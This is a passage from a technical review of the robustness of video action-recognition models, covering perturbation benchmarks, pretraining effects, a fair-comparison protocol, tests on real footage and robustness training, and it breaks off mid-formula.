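The transformers are clearly ahead on average, and about half of their lead comes from noise. Excluding noise, MViT's mean is 91% and TimeSformer's 90%, against 84% to 85% for the convolutional networks. In Schiappa and colleagues' results for individual perturbations, Gaussian noise produced one of the largest gaps. MViT kept 87% of its accuracy, the 3D ResNet 47% and SlowFast 36%. But a convolutional network, X3D, did best under defocus blur, at 85%.

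Differences in clean accuracy can't explain much of this. Clean accuracies calculated from the noise scores are about 72% to 77% for the four convolutional networks. SlowFast had the highest clean accuracy but kept the smallest share of it under noise.

### Results on SSv2-P

On SSv2-P, TimeSformer has a published mean of 77% and X3D has 76%, well ahead of I3D at 64% and SlowFast at 58%. The published tables don't include MViT.

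All four means are higher than the averages of the group scores beside them. X3D's blur score of 67% is probably the misprint in its scores, because its scores for the three kinds of blur average 84%. The comparison below uses 84%.

| Share of clean accuracy kept on SSv2-P (%) | X3D | TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 67 | 59 |
| Blur | 84 | 74 |
| Compression | 78 | 73 |
| Camera motion | 67 | 78 |
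| Timing | 61 | 78 |
| Average of the five groups | 71 | 72 |

TimeSformer leads by one point with either set of means, but each model has a much larger lead in some of the tests. On perturbed SSv2 videos, X3D kept more of its accuracy under all ten types of noise, blur and compression, averaging 75% against TimeSformer's 68%. On Kinetics400-P, the same ten types gave the opposite result, with 74% for X3D and 86% for TimeSformer. X3D also seems to have been more accurate on clean SSv2 videos, at about 61% against 54%, so its advantage there wasn't due to a lower starting accuracy.

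TimeSformer made up for weaker results elsewhere by outperforming X3D under timing changes and camera motion. Its advantage under camera motion comes almost entirely from the test that tilts each frame by a different angle, where it kept 73% and X3D kept 39%. The two models were within a point of each other under a fixed tilt and under simulated shaking. TimeSformer's advantage under timing changes is harder to interpret, because its wide frame spacing protects it from most jumbling and the reversal scores depend on doubtful labels.

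Schiappa and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may be more robust to changes in appearance on a dataset where timing matters. X3D's results fit that idea, but under noise I3D kept 40% of its accuracy and SlowFast 22%, both far less than TimeSformer. X3D's result is therefore better treated as specific to X3D until someone has tested similar networks.

### What else differs between the models

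Schiappa and colleagues used available implementations and pretrained weights, each with its original settings. The models therefore differ in much more than architecture.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Operations per input (billions) | Frames | Spacing | Length covered (video frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet | 32.5 | 55.1 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| I3D | 28.0 | 75.1 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| SlowFast | 34.6 | 66.6 | 32 | 2 | 64 |
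| X3D | 3.8 | 5.15 | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| MViT | 36.6 | 70.7 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| TimeSformer | 122 | 196 | 8 | 32 | 256 |

TimeSformer is by far the largest model and covers four times as much video as most of the others, so comparing it with a 3D ResNet gives only weak evidence about attention. MViT and SlowFast are a much better match because they have nearly the same number of parameters, need nearly the same computation and cover the same length of video. Yet MViT kept 91% of its accuracy on Kinetics400-P, while SlowFast kept 78%. Size can't explain that gap, although differences in training might.

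The number of frames doesn't explain the transformers' lead either. SlowFast had the most frames and did worst under noise, even though more frames should help a network average out noise.

All six models took input at the same resolution, 224 × 224 pixels. Adding R(2+1)D at its original input size of 112 × 112 would skew the comparison, because shrinking the frames further would weaken any noise added before resizing.

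#### Pretraining

Schiappa and colleagues tested pretraining directly on UCF101-P. They trained five of the models from scratch on UCF101 and also fine-tuned versions that had already learned from Kinetics-400. These are the averages of the five group scores:

| Share of clean accuracy kept on UCF101-P (%) | From scratch | Pretrained on Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet | 69 | 69 |
| I3D | 72 | 70 |
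| SlowFast | 65 | 66 |
| X3D | 73 | 68 |
| MViT | 73 | 86 |
| TimeSformer | not tested | 88 |

Without pretraining, MViT was no more robust than X3D. Pretraining raised MViT's retained share by 13 points, while the convolutional networks' shares barely changed or fell. This agrees with Schiappa and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining improves the robustness of transformers more than that of convolutional networks. A comparison of a pretrained transformer with other networks may therefore be measuring the benefit of pretraining.

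The share of clean accuracy retained on perturbed video understates how much convolutional networks gain from pretraining. Pretraining raised X3D's clean accuracy from about 59% to about 83%, according to figures calculated back from its noise scores. Its average accuracy on perturbed video therefore rose from roughly 43% to 57%, even though it retained a smaller share of its clean accuracy.

UCF101 is small, so a transformer trained only on it may not have learned enough to show what the architecture can do. MViT and X3D might not tie if both were trained from scratch on all of Kinetics.

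Pretraining may also have affected the benchmark by Yi and colleagues. TimeSformer reached 82.2% on clean Mini Kinetics, 9.2 points above the next-best model. The original TimeSformer started with weights from an image transformer, but Yi and colleagues don't say whether their TimeSformer or the convolutional networks started with weights from image models.

### Does a larger network help?

Yi and colleagues conclude that robustness rises with computation and model size, and warn that this conflicts with the trend towards efficient models. But Schiappa and colleagues conclude that a larger model isn't necessarily more robust. Each conclusion is consistent with the results for the models in that study.

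Yi and colleagues' main evidence comes from three networks built on ResNet-50:

| Model | Operations per input (billions) | Share kept, Mini Kinetics-C (%) | Share kept, Mini SSV2-C, recalculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-50 | 180.2 | 81.1 | 76.8 |
| SlowFast | 46.5 | 78.5 | 74.3 |
| X3D-M | 17.5 | 77.6 | 78.7 |

On Mini Kinetics-C, the retained share falls with computation. On Mini SSV2-C, the network that uses the least computation kept the largest share, which also holds for the printed scores. TimeSformer has 121.3 million parameters and the best average result, which seems to support the argument for size. But it is the only transformer among the eight models, so its result could come from its size, architecture or training.

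It is hard to detect an effect of size among the six models that Schiappa and colleagues tested. Four have between 28 and 37 million parameters, so only X3D and TimeSformer differ greatly in size from the rest. X3D is about a ninth the size of the 3D ResNet and kept the same average share of its accuracy on Kinetics400-P. TimeSformer is more than three times the size of MViT and kept slightly less. Including MViT, a second and smaller transformer, helped to separate the effects of size and architecture, which Yi and colleagues' selection of models couldn't do.

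The two studies also disagree about how the 3D ResNet and X3D compare. The 3D ResNet kept 3.5 points more of its accuracy than X3D in Yi and colleagues' test on Kinetics videos, but the two were equally robust in Schiappa and colleagues' test.

Training is a likely reason. Yi and colleagues trained all their models with the same initial learning rate and mostly the same batch size. Their X3D-M reached only 62.6% on clean videos, over 10 points below 3D ResNet-50. Schiappa and colleagues' X3D reached about 76% on clean videos, slightly above their 3D ResNet, even though their version of Kinetics had twice as many classes. They averaged ten clips per video, which raises accuracy, but did so for both models. Yi and colleagues' shared training settings probably suited X3D poorly. If small, efficient networks are badly trained, robustness will appear to rise with size.

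The most direct evidence on network size comes from Yi and colleagues, who replaced 3D ResNet-18 with 3D ResNet-50. Average accuracy under corruption rose by 5.9 points on Mini Kinetics-C and by 3.3 on Mini SSV2-C, using recalculated scores for the second dataset. The share of clean accuracy retained under corruption barely changed, going from 80.5% to 81.1% on the first dataset and from 76.9% to 76.8% on the second. The larger network was therefore more accurate on corrupted footage mainly because it was more accurate overall. An operator with enough computing power would still benefit from using it.

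### What newer transformers add

Recent work has mostly compared transformers with other transformers, so it provides little evidence about convolutional networks. But the results show how much robustness can vary within one architecture.

*RobustFormer* tested VideoMAE on most of the Kinetics400-P perturbations. VideoMAE kept 86% of its clean accuracy on average, close to TimeSformer's 88%. It kept 92% under noise but only 43% under the random shifts that imitate camera shake. The six older models had kept between 89% and 99% under the same kind of perturbation. VideoMAE was also weak under zoom blur, where it kept 65%, compared with 89% for TimeSformer and 90% for MViT.

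These comparisons between papers need caution. *RobustFormer* reprints some scores for SlowFast and TimeSformer that differ from the tables published by Schiappa and colleagues, and its timing group contains only the two kinds of jumbling. If its shifts were also larger than theirs, the 43% figure would exaggerate VideoMAE's weakness. The gap is still large enough to justify testing any VideoMAE model for camera shake before using it with a pole-mounted camera.

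The paper's own models use a wavelet transform to separate coarse detail from fine detail, then discard the fine detail that noise affects most. They kept 86% to 87% on average, almost the same as VideoMAE, and were just as weak under random shifts, so the change made to resist noise did not help with shifts.

The encoders in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* are more closely matched. The main comparison uses four transformers of the same size class (ViT-L), each frozen and followed by a classifier with about 15.9 million parameters. They differ mainly in how they were trained on video. On the kitchen videos, V-JEPA 2.1's retained share was about 21 points higher than VideoPrism's, although their architectures are similar. That gap is larger than MViT's 13-point lead over the weakest convolutional network on Kinetics400-P.

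The paper attributes the differences to the pretraining task. VideoMAEv2 has to reconstruct hidden pixels, so it is penalised for ignoring texture and lighting. V-JEPA instead predicts the features of hidden regions. If two videos differ only in noise or brightness, their features can be nearly the same, and training does little to make the model preserve the difference. The results fit this explanation, but resolution and clip length also varied between the encoders, and the paper does not claim to have proven that the pretraining task is the cause.

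More pretraining data doesn't seem to explain this. V-JEPA 1 has the same architecture and pretraining task as V-JEPA 2 but was pretrained on about a tenth as much data. On the kitchen videos, it kept slightly more of its accuracy than V-JEPA 2 did when the input was perturbed, although its accuracy on unperturbed videos was about 10 points lower.

Similar transformers also differ in how they use the direction of time. When the researchers reversed SSv2 clips, they counted how often a changed prediction moved to the opposite class, such as from pushing to pulling. They then combined this with the change in the encoder's features:

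score = (share of changed predictions that move to the opposite class) × (1 − cosine similarity of the forward and reversed features)

The V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and nine times as high as VideoPrism. This is a fairer reversal test than scoring the predictions against the original labels. But multiplying the two parts makes it unclear why a score is low, so a tester should also report each part separately.

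*Brain-Aligned Multi-Stream Video Transformers with Sparse Self-Selection* compared TimeSformer with new transformers that process video in several streams. Random changes to colour and geometry lowered accuracy by about 0.6% to 1.3% on Kinetics-400 and by 14% to 21% on SSv2. The new models lost less accuracy than TimeSformer, but the drop varied much more between datasets than between models. Changes that lower accuracy by about 1% on Kinetics are too mild to separate good designs from bad ones.

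### A protocol for a fair comparison

An operator choosing between finished models can test them with their usual weights and inputs and compare their accuracy within the system's computing limits. For this choice, it doesn't matter whether the best model does well because of attention or pretraining. To support a claim about architecture, a tester has to run a controlled experiment with networks trained specifically for the comparison.

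The comparison needs matched networks, and the designs by Tran and colleagues are a good starting point. They are versions of one residual network with full 3D filters, factorised filters, or 2D filters. The 2D version processes each frame separately and combines the results only at the end, so comparing the others with it shows how much each way of handling time adds. The tester also needs a transformer with about the same number of parameters and operations. MViT and SlowFast are fairly close on both, so such a match is possible across architectures.

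Every network should receive the same frames at the same resolution, with the same number of clips and crops. If a transformer normally uses eight widely spaced frames, the tester can run a second comparison with that setting for all the networks. Any shuffling should come after frame sampling.

All the networks should learn from the same videos, with the same random changes to the training frames. They can use different learning rates, because a rate that suits a 3D ResNet can harm X3D. It is fairer to give each design the same number of trial runs and choose its settings by clean accuracy on separate validation videos. Pretraining should be compared separately, first with every network trained from scratch and then with every network pretrained on the same data. The networks can't all start from the same weights, because a transformer can't load a convolutional network's filters.

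Testing only one size of each design might favour one family. With three sizes of each, the tester can plot accuracy under corruption against computation and compare the curves. The tester can also compare the networks at equal clean accuracy, as Broomé and colleagues did.

Training each design several times helps distinguish a real difference between designs from variation between runs. If the retained share varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, then with five runs of each design, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(2/5) = 0.63 points and a 95% interval of about ±1.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a gap like the one between MViT and SlowFast. Detecting a 0.2-point difference, like the one between S3D and I3D on Mini Kinetics-C, would take about 200 runs of each.

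X3D did worse than TimeSformer under noise, blur and compression on Kinetics, but better under the same perturbations on SSv2. A comparison should therefore include both kinds of video. It should also report each group of perturbations separately, because large differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

Training four designs in three sizes, five times each on two datasets, takes 120 runs, or 240 with the pretraining comparison. Few teams have the resources for that. A smaller study could use one size and train from scratch, which takes 40 runs. Comparing only the full and factorised networks would reduce this to 20 and still supply the missing corruption results for R(2+1)D.

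## Checking the result against real changes in footage

A perturbation sweep alters videos from the original test set. It can add fog or drop frames, but the places, people and camera angles stay the same. A classifier used with a street camera will receive footage of places and people that were in none of its training videos, and a sweep can't measure its accuracy on such footage. The tester should therefore check the sweep's ranking of models against real footage that differs from the training data.

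### Evidence from image classifiers

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers in 213 settings, including artificial corruptions and newly collected photographs. One of the new sets, ImageNetV2, follows the original ImageNet test set's collection process as closely as possible.

More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, so Taori and colleagues separated this effect from robustness. They used 78 standard models to fit a curve, β, that predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the original one. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

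effective robustness = A_new − β(A_clean)

Suppose a model scores 80% on the original photographs and 70% on the new ones. If standard models that score 80% on the originals usually score 68% on the new ones, this model's effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

For models with extra training data or special training for robustness, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. No single corruption predicted the results on all the new sets, although brightness changes and Gaussian blur did better than most. Clean accuracy predicted the standard models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and a high score under corruption added little information about a model.

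*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), by Hendrycks and colleagues, provides some evidence to the contrary. It introduced ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, and found that training on artificially distorted images improved accuracy on these renditions. Taori and colleagues confirmed this with their own measure, effective robustness, which was 11.2 points on ImageNet-R when the new training method was combined with an older one. Artificial changes may help more when they resemble the real shift, and a painting, like many distortions, changes an object's texture but keeps its shape.

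These results show that a tester can't assume a sweep will predict failures well. They are several years old and concern still images, so we can't infer from them how well a sweep predicts failures in current video classifiers.

### Frames a fraction of a second apart

Real video also contains small changes that no program added. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames on either side (about 0.3 seconds each way). Four reviewers removed neighbouring frames that looked noticeably different or had the wrong label. The researchers then compared a classifier's accuracy on the chosen frames with its accuracy on the groups, counting a group as wrong if the classifier got any frame in it wrong.

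The 45 classifiers' accuracy fell by a median of about 16 percentage points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. Part of this drop comes from the strict scoring rule, which counts a group of 21 frames as correct only if the classifier labels every frame correctly. A classifier that got 1% of frames wrong at random would get only 81% of groups right. Mistakes on neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real effect is smaller, but the median drops still overstate the loss on a typical frame.

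Classifiers that were more accurate on the chosen frames were also more accurate on the worst frames, in a roughly linear relationship, but even the best lost 14 points on the first dataset and 8 on the second. Training on noise, blur or JPEG compression didn't reduce the loss much, which fits the weak link that Taori and colleagues found.

These are image models applied to single video frames. A video classifier combines many frames, so one difficult frame may matter less. To find out, the tester can move the clip's starting point by a few frames and count how often the predicted label changes. This needs no new footage or labels. However, if the action begins or ends near the edge of the clip, the new label may be correct.

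### UCF101-DS

UCF101-DS, the set of 4,708 real clips from Schiappa and colleagues, tests larger changes. It covers 63 "distribution shifts", each a search term. Schiappa and colleagues searched YouTube for the name of an action plus up to two of these terms, sometimes with an extra word such as "prank" or "reaction". They kept videos shorter than 60 seconds and at least 256 pixels high and wide, cut them into clips of less than 10 seconds, and checked by hand that the clips showed the right action.

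Their paper mentions 15 categories of shift but lists 14, which together account for all the clips:

| Category | Examples of search terms | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Point of view | go pro, shaky, upside down | 992 |
| Outdoor scenery | at the beach, desert, underwater | 777 |
| Lighting | low light, at night | 616 |
| Style | animation, vintage | 535 |
| Actor | animal, costume, toy | 420 |
| Obscure | unusual | 378 |
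| Weather | fog, rain, snow | 287 |
| Speed | slow motion, fastest | 251 |
| Crowd | crowd | 176 |
| Indoor scenery | at the gym, in court | 96 |
| Occlusion | obstructed view | 59 |
| Ethnicity | African, Asian | 50 |
| Age | kids, old person | 47 |
| Behaviour | prank, scary | 24 |

Schiappa and colleagues compared MViT with ResNet50, a convolutional network. MViT was usually more robust when both models were trained on ordinary UCF101 videos, but training them on perturbed videos reversed the order. MViT handled changes in ethnicity, occlusion and scenery better, while ResNet50 handled changes in playback speed and age better. Neither model was generally robust to these real changes.

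The results for the small categories are uncertain because many clips come from the same video. The dataset has only 536 videos, about nine clips per video. One haircut video supplied 76 clips, more than any of the four smallest categories contains. MViT classified 32 of them correctly and ResNet50 got 18 right, so one such video could determine which model scores higher in a category.

With 47 independent clips, an accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of 7 points. If the clips came from five videos and a model got either all or none of each video's clips right, the standard error would be 22 points. The true standard error is probably between these, so ResNet50's lead on age is weak evidence of a real difference. The scenery results are more reliable because they are based on 873 indoor and outdoor clips.

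MViT also did better than the 3D ResNet, a network similar to ResNet50, in the sweep on UCF101-P. But two models would come out in the same order half the time by chance, so checking whether a sweep predicts results on real footage requires more models.

### The best model depends on the shift

Sarkar, Beirami and Etemad (2023), in *Uncovering the Hidden Dynamics of Video Self-supervised Learning under Distribution Shifts*, compared six ways of training a video model without labels. They used 17 pairs of datasets, each with one set similar to the labelled training videos and one that differed from them in a known way. Some pairs tested unfamiliar actions, and the rest covered four kinds of shift:

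- context, such as mime artists performing without the usual objects and scenery;
- viewpoint, such as a camera worn by the actor;
- actor, such as an animal instead of a person;
- source, meaning another dataset with the same actions.

Two of the methods, v-SimCLR and v-MoCo, are contrastive. They train a model to give similar features to clips from the same video and different features to clips from different videos. Three others, v-BYOL, v-SimSiam and v-DINO, use only pairs of clips from the same video. The sixth, v-MAE, trains the model to fill in hidden parts of a video. All six used the same transformer design and the same Kinetics-400 videos. For comparison, the researchers also trained a supervised model, which learned from labels.

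In *Multimodal Learning from Videos* (Sarkar, 2025), models fine-tuned on labelled videos averaged 71.9% accuracy on similar footage and 37.4% on shifted footage. Frozen models with only a linear classifier trained on top averaged 63.2% and 31.5%. In both cases, accuracy fell by about half on the shifted footage.

The table shows the fine-tuned models' scores on shifted footage, with the best in bold. v-SimSiam and v-DINO didn't lead in any of these tests. The first-person row gives mean average precision, a score for videos with several labels. The other rows give accuracy.

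| Shifted footage (%) | Supervised | v-SimCLR | v-MoCo | v-BYOL | v-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mime, 50 actions | 19.0 | 19.1 | 20.5 | 21.1 | **26.0** |
| First-person view | 13.6 | 15.6 | **16.1** | 15.1 | 14.2 |
| Surveillance view, low resolution | 24.5 | 28.0 | 27.6 | 24.7 | **29.1** |
| Synthetic video seen from above | 44.3 | **63.1** | 62.8 | 56.2 | 61.1 |
| Animals | 69.6 | **73.2** | 71.4 | 71.4 | 72.6 |
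| HMDB51, after training on UCF101 | 56.3 | 53.7 | 55.7 | **59.4** | 55.3 |
| UCF101, after training on HMDB51 | 51.1 | 56.7 | 58.3 | **60.4** | 43.6 |

No method was best on every test. v-MAE did best on mime but came last among models trained on HMDB51 and tested on UCF101. Accuracy on ordinary videos didn't predict the mime result, since v-MAE scored 81.4% on them and v-SimCLR scored 81.8%.

A test that changes one thing at a time could miss a weakness that appears when two shifts are combined. The supervised model trailed v-SimCLR by 18.8 points on synthetic video seen from above, but by only 2.8 points on the matching ordinary videos.

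Artificial timing changes would have given a misleading picture of v-MAE. When the researchers froze, skipped or reversed frames, the frozen v-MAE model did worst of all. Yet on two mime tests, with 10 and 50 actions, it kept 40% and 22% of its clean accuracy, more than every model except the supervised one. (Its accuracy on the 50-action test was still the lowest, at 12.3%, because it had started from the lowest clean accuracy.)

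Sarkar attributes this to v-MAE learning more about change over time. In a separate test with videos of moving toys, its features were among the best at separating the movements but among the worst at separating the objects. A model that relies on movement should lose accuracy when frames are out of order, but lose less than other models when the usual scenery is missing, as in mime. A timing sweep can therefore penalise a model for relying on movement, even though it needs to do so when the context changes in real footage.

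In *How Severe Is Benchmark-Sensitivity in Video Self-Supervised Learning?*, Thoker, Doughty and colleagues ran more than 500 experiments with nine self-supervised methods and similarly concluded that scores on the usual benchmarks are poor indicators of how well the methods generalise.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a new place is

Before paying to label footage from a new site, an operator may want to know how much it differs from the training data. In *Ego4OOD*, Vaseqi and Clark (2026) propose a measure of this difference that needs no action labels. They tested it on 20,096 first-person clips from eight locations, grouped into nine broad activities such as food preparation and gardening.

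A pretrained SlowFast network first turns each clip into a list of features. A clustering program then groups similar clips from all the locations and replaces each clip's features with the centre of its group. Averaging these centres for one location gives a single point that represents it. The last step measures the distances from that point to the points for the other seven locations and combines their mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ:

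domain shift score = μ + 2σ

Vaseqi and Clark trained classifiers on seven locations at a time and tested them on the eighth. MLP-Lite is their own small network, and CIR is an earlier method that also learns from written descriptions of the clips.

| Test location | Shift score | CIR accuracy (%) | MLP-Lite accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6.78 | 46.4 | 45.8 |
| Facebook Reality Labs office | 5.90 | 25.7 | 36.2 |
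| US, Minnesota | 5.55 | 50.3 | 49.5 |
| UK | 5.33 | 63.3 | 65.4 |
| Saudi Arabia | 5.32 | 77.7 | 53.6 |
| US, Carnegie Mellon | 5.31 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Italy | 5.30 | 52.7 | 52.0 |
| Japan | 5.25 | 77.3 | 77.7 |

They conclude that a higher score predicts lower accuracy. The rank correlations calculated from the table support this (−0.71 for CIR and −0.74 for MLP-Lite), but with eight locations, the 95% confidence interval for CIR runs from about −0.94 to −0.02. The score also misses some large differences in accuracy. India has the highest score, but both classifiers did worst on the office footage. The last five locations have nearly the same score, yet CIR's accuracy on them ranges from 52% to 78%.

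The formula may be part of the problem. India is far from every other location, with a mean distance of 6.30 and a standard deviation of only 0.24. The other seven locations each have a mean below 1.8 and a standard deviation of about 2, which happens when six distances are small and one is large. Their scores therefore depend mostly on their distance from India. A tester with a new site would learn more from its separate distances to each training location, especially the nearest ones.

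The two classifiers also show why an average over several places can't replace a local test. CIR's accuracy was 1.7 points higher than MLP-Lite's on average, but it was 10 points lower in the office and 24 points higher in Saudi Arabia.

### Testing on footage from the place of use

A few hundred labelled clips from the actual camera are enough for a useful check. Jon, Jin and Kim (2026) argue in *EV-CLIP* that labelling a set this small is realistic even where collecting a large one is too expensive. They use such clips to adapt a model to dark or first-person footage, but clips gathered the same way can also be used for testing, as long as no clip is used for both.

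#### Collecting the clips

For a street camera, the tester should draw clips at random from different hours, days and kinds of weather. Fights are rare, so a random sample may contain none. The tester can add recorded fights, but should separately report the share of fights each model detects and its false alarms on ordinary footage. Taking only one clip from each fight helps keep the clips independent.

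Collecting only the current model's mistakes would make the test unfair, because its difficulty would depend on the model used to choose the examples. This happened with ImageNet-A, one of the sets that Taori and colleagues used, which contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to random guessing on it, while above that level scores rose very quickly with model accuracy.

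Two people should label each clip without seeing any model's prediction. As in the sweep, the tester should report unreadable clips separately.

#### Comparing the rankings

The tester runs every candidate model on the new clips with the same settings as in the sweep, then compares the resulting ranking with the sweep's. For example, model A might have a mean corrupted accuracy of 66% in the sweep and model B 63%, while on 400 street clips A scores 61% and B scores 67%. A alone is right on 30 of those clips and B alone on 54. By the paired formula, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 10.5, so B is probably better at this site.

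If the interval had included zero, the tester would have had no good reason to overturn the sweep's ranking based on the site test. The tester could then have collected more clips, or chosen a model based on the sweep and the cost of running each one.

#### When the rankings disagree

If the difference is clear and the clips represent normal use, the result from the site should decide which model to install there. The disagreement between the two tests is still worth investigating, because it can reveal a fault in either one. The tester can take the clips that only one model classified correctly and sort them by visible conditions, such as darkness, rain, camera angle or crowding.

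If most of them show rain, the sweep may have included rain at the wrong strength or given it too little weight. The tester can check this by adjusting the severity levels to match the footage and rerunning the sweep. If most involve an unusual camera angle, changing the weights won't help, and the tester needs more real footage from that angle.

Sometimes the classes become harder to tell apart. Jon and colleagues measure this by averaging each class's features and calculating the distances between the averages. If the averages for "fight" and "hug" are much closer in street footage than in the original test set, the new viewpoint or lighting may be hiding the difference between the two actions.

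The sweep can also be right about conditions that the site test lacks, such as snow when the clips were collected in July. If B does better on the July footage but fails under simulated snow, the operator could install B for the summer and repeat the test on winter clips before relying on it in that season.

When a tester chooses the best of several models by their scores on one set of clips, the winner's score is slightly too high because it partly reflects luck. Before choosing, the tester should set aside some clips, preferably from different days, and use them only to estimate the chosen model's accuracy.

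## Training for robustness and testing again

When a sweep or a site test shows that a classifier is weak against a fault, the obvious remedy is to train it on videos with that fault. This usually raises accuracy under that fault but often lowers it on clean video and under other faults, so the tester has to run the whole sweep again. However, the perturbations used in training no longer give a fair test.

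### Training on random noise

Adding random noise to training images often makes image classifiers more robust. Yi and colleagues tried the same with video. They added Gaussian noise to the training videos of a 3D ResNet-18, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for one network and 0.2 for another. These are the results on Mini Kinetics-C:

| Accuracy (%) | Trained on clean video | Trained with noise of 0.1 | Trained with noise of 0.2 |
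|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.2 | 63.6 | 57.8 |
| Shot noise | 47.7 | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| Rain | 45.8 | 50.6 | 46.6 |
| Fog | 40.5 | 28.7 | 14.0 |
| Contrast | 43.0 | 28.2 | 16.9 |
| Motion blur | 53.4 | 45.4 | 37.2 |
| Average of the other seven | 58.4 | 55.1 | 50.0 |
| mPC | 53.3 | 50.1 | 43.8 |

Training with the weaker noise improved accuracy only under shot noise and rain, which Yi and colleagues consider similar to Gaussian noise, and lowered it under the other ten corruptions. Accuracy rose and fell under the same corruptions on Mini SSV2-C, where mPC dropped from 40.8% (the recalculated figure) to 36.0%.

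Yi and colleagues conjecture that random noise in each frame adds false temporal information. The noise changes from one frame to the next, which could obscure the real changes the network needs to learn from. A limited literature search found no test of this. One could test it directly by training two networks with equally strong noise, one with a new pattern in every frame and one with a single pattern throughout each clip. If the conjecture is right, the second network should lose less accuracy.

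Noise that damages temporal information should do more harm on SSv2, where labels often depend on movement. The existing results give this mixed support. With the weaker noise, clean accuracy fell more on Mini SSV2 than on Mini Kinetics (5.5 points against 2.6), but with the stronger noise it fell less (7.3 points against 8.4).

The large losses under fog and low contrast may have a simpler cause. A network trained on noisy frames has to ignore small differences between neighbouring pixels. Noise of 0.1 is about 25 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Strong fog or low contrast can reduce the brightness difference across real edges to less than that, so the network may ignore those edges too. This would happen even in a single frame.

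### Training on one corruption at a time

In a second experiment, Yi and colleagues used 40 classes from Mini Kinetics. They trained one 3D ResNet-18 on clean video and 12 others on one corruption each, at severity level 3. Nine of the 12 had a lower mPC than the clean-trained network, even though each one's mPC included the corruption it had trained on. Ten had lower accuracy on clean video. The fog-trained network had the lowest clean accuracy, so low that its mPC was 100.5% of it.

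Training on a corruption helped under that corruption, by 16.2 points for shot noise but only 1.0 for packet loss and 0.4 for a changed frame rate. The network trained on bit errors did better under packet loss (75.1%) than the one trained on packet loss (73.0%).

A specialised network can still be the right choice for an operator who knows the camera's main fault. The network trained on shot noise scored 73.6% on noisy video and 71.5% on clean video, compared with 57.4% and 78.9% for the network trained on clean video. It gains 16.2 points on noisy clips and loses 7.4 on clean ones, so it is more accurate overall if more than 7.4/(7.4 + 16.2) = 31% of the footage is noisy. If the noise appears only at night, the operator could switch networks at dusk.

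### Training on several perturbations

Schiappa and colleagues got more encouraging results. They trained networks on perturbations at levels 1 to 3, tested them at levels 4 and 5, and kept some perturbations out of training. They trained some networks on spatial perturbations, some on temporal ones, some on a mixture, and others with PixMix, which blends frames with fractal images.

On UCF101-P, ResNet50 became more robust after training on spatial perturbations or with PixMix, but less robust after training on the mixture. ResNet50, a convolutional network, seemed to benefit more from training on spatial perturbations than MViT, a transformer.

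They also tested the networks on the real footage of UCF101-DS, using this score:

score = 1 − (A_clean-trained − A_perturbation-trained) / A_perturbation-trained

A score above 1 means that training on perturbed video helped.

| Training perturbations | ResNet50 | X3D | R2D1 (presumably R(2+1)D) | MViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1.16 | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| Temporal | 1.12 | 0.90 | 1.16 | 0.21 |
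| Mixture | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.59 |
| PixMix | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The three convolutional networks improved in eight of 12 cases, and MViT got worse in all four. The formula simplifies to 2 minus the ratio of old accuracy to new, so X3D's 1.25 means its accuracy rose by about a third, and MViT's 0.08 means its accuracy roughly halved.

Schiappa and colleagues conclude that training on perturbed data benefits convolutional models more than transformers. The results on real footage fit that conclusion, but they include only one transformer, MViT. It lost half its accuracy, a drop large enough to suggest that something went wrong in its training, such as an unsuitable learning rate. Testing a second transformer, with training settings chosen for perturbed video, would help show whether the conclusion holds.

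The PixMix result is also somewhat relevant to the conjecture about false temporal information. Schiappa and colleagues chose a different fractal for every frame, which adds changes unrelated to the action, and ResNet50 still improved. But UCF101 labels rarely depend on frame order, so a network could lose temporal information on that dataset without losing much accuracy.

### Why the two studies disagree

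Schiappa and colleagues note that their findings on training differ from those of Yi and colleagues. They attribute the differences between the studies to their own full-size datasets and wider range of temporal perturbations. Dataset size is unlikely to explain the training results, because UCF101 has fewer than 10,000 training videos, while 40 Kinetics classes have roughly 24,000.

The variety of the training perturbations is a more likely reason. In the 40-class experiment, Yi and colleagues trained each network on one corruption at one strength, so it could adapt to that corruption at the expense of everything else, whereas Schiappa and colleagues used several perturbations at three strengths. The small size of UCF101 may also have helped, because perturbed copies add variety that a small dataset lacks.

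The two studies also measured success differently. Yi and colleagues averaged results over 12 synthetic corruptions, most of them unlike the one used in training. The UCF101-DS score is based on accuracy on real clips with unusual places, actors or viewpoints. Training could improve one score without improving the other. For ResNet50, the mixture lowered robustness on UCF101-P but slightly raised accuracy on UCF101-DS.

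### Searching for the hardest changes

A tester who picks training perturbations by hand may pick ones the network already handles well. In *Adversarial Augmentation Training Makes Action Recognition Models More Robust*, Kim, Gowda and colleagues (2024) instead use a training process that searches for difficult perturbations, with two stages in each training step.

In the first stage, the classifier stays fixed. A second model alters the video, starting from random settings, and the software adjusts those settings in whatever direction increases the classifier's error. In the second stage, the altering model stays fixed and the classifier learns from both versions of the video. With x for the original, x* for the altered version and L for the usual classification loss, the total loss is

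α L(x) + (1 − α) L(x*) − γ H(x*)

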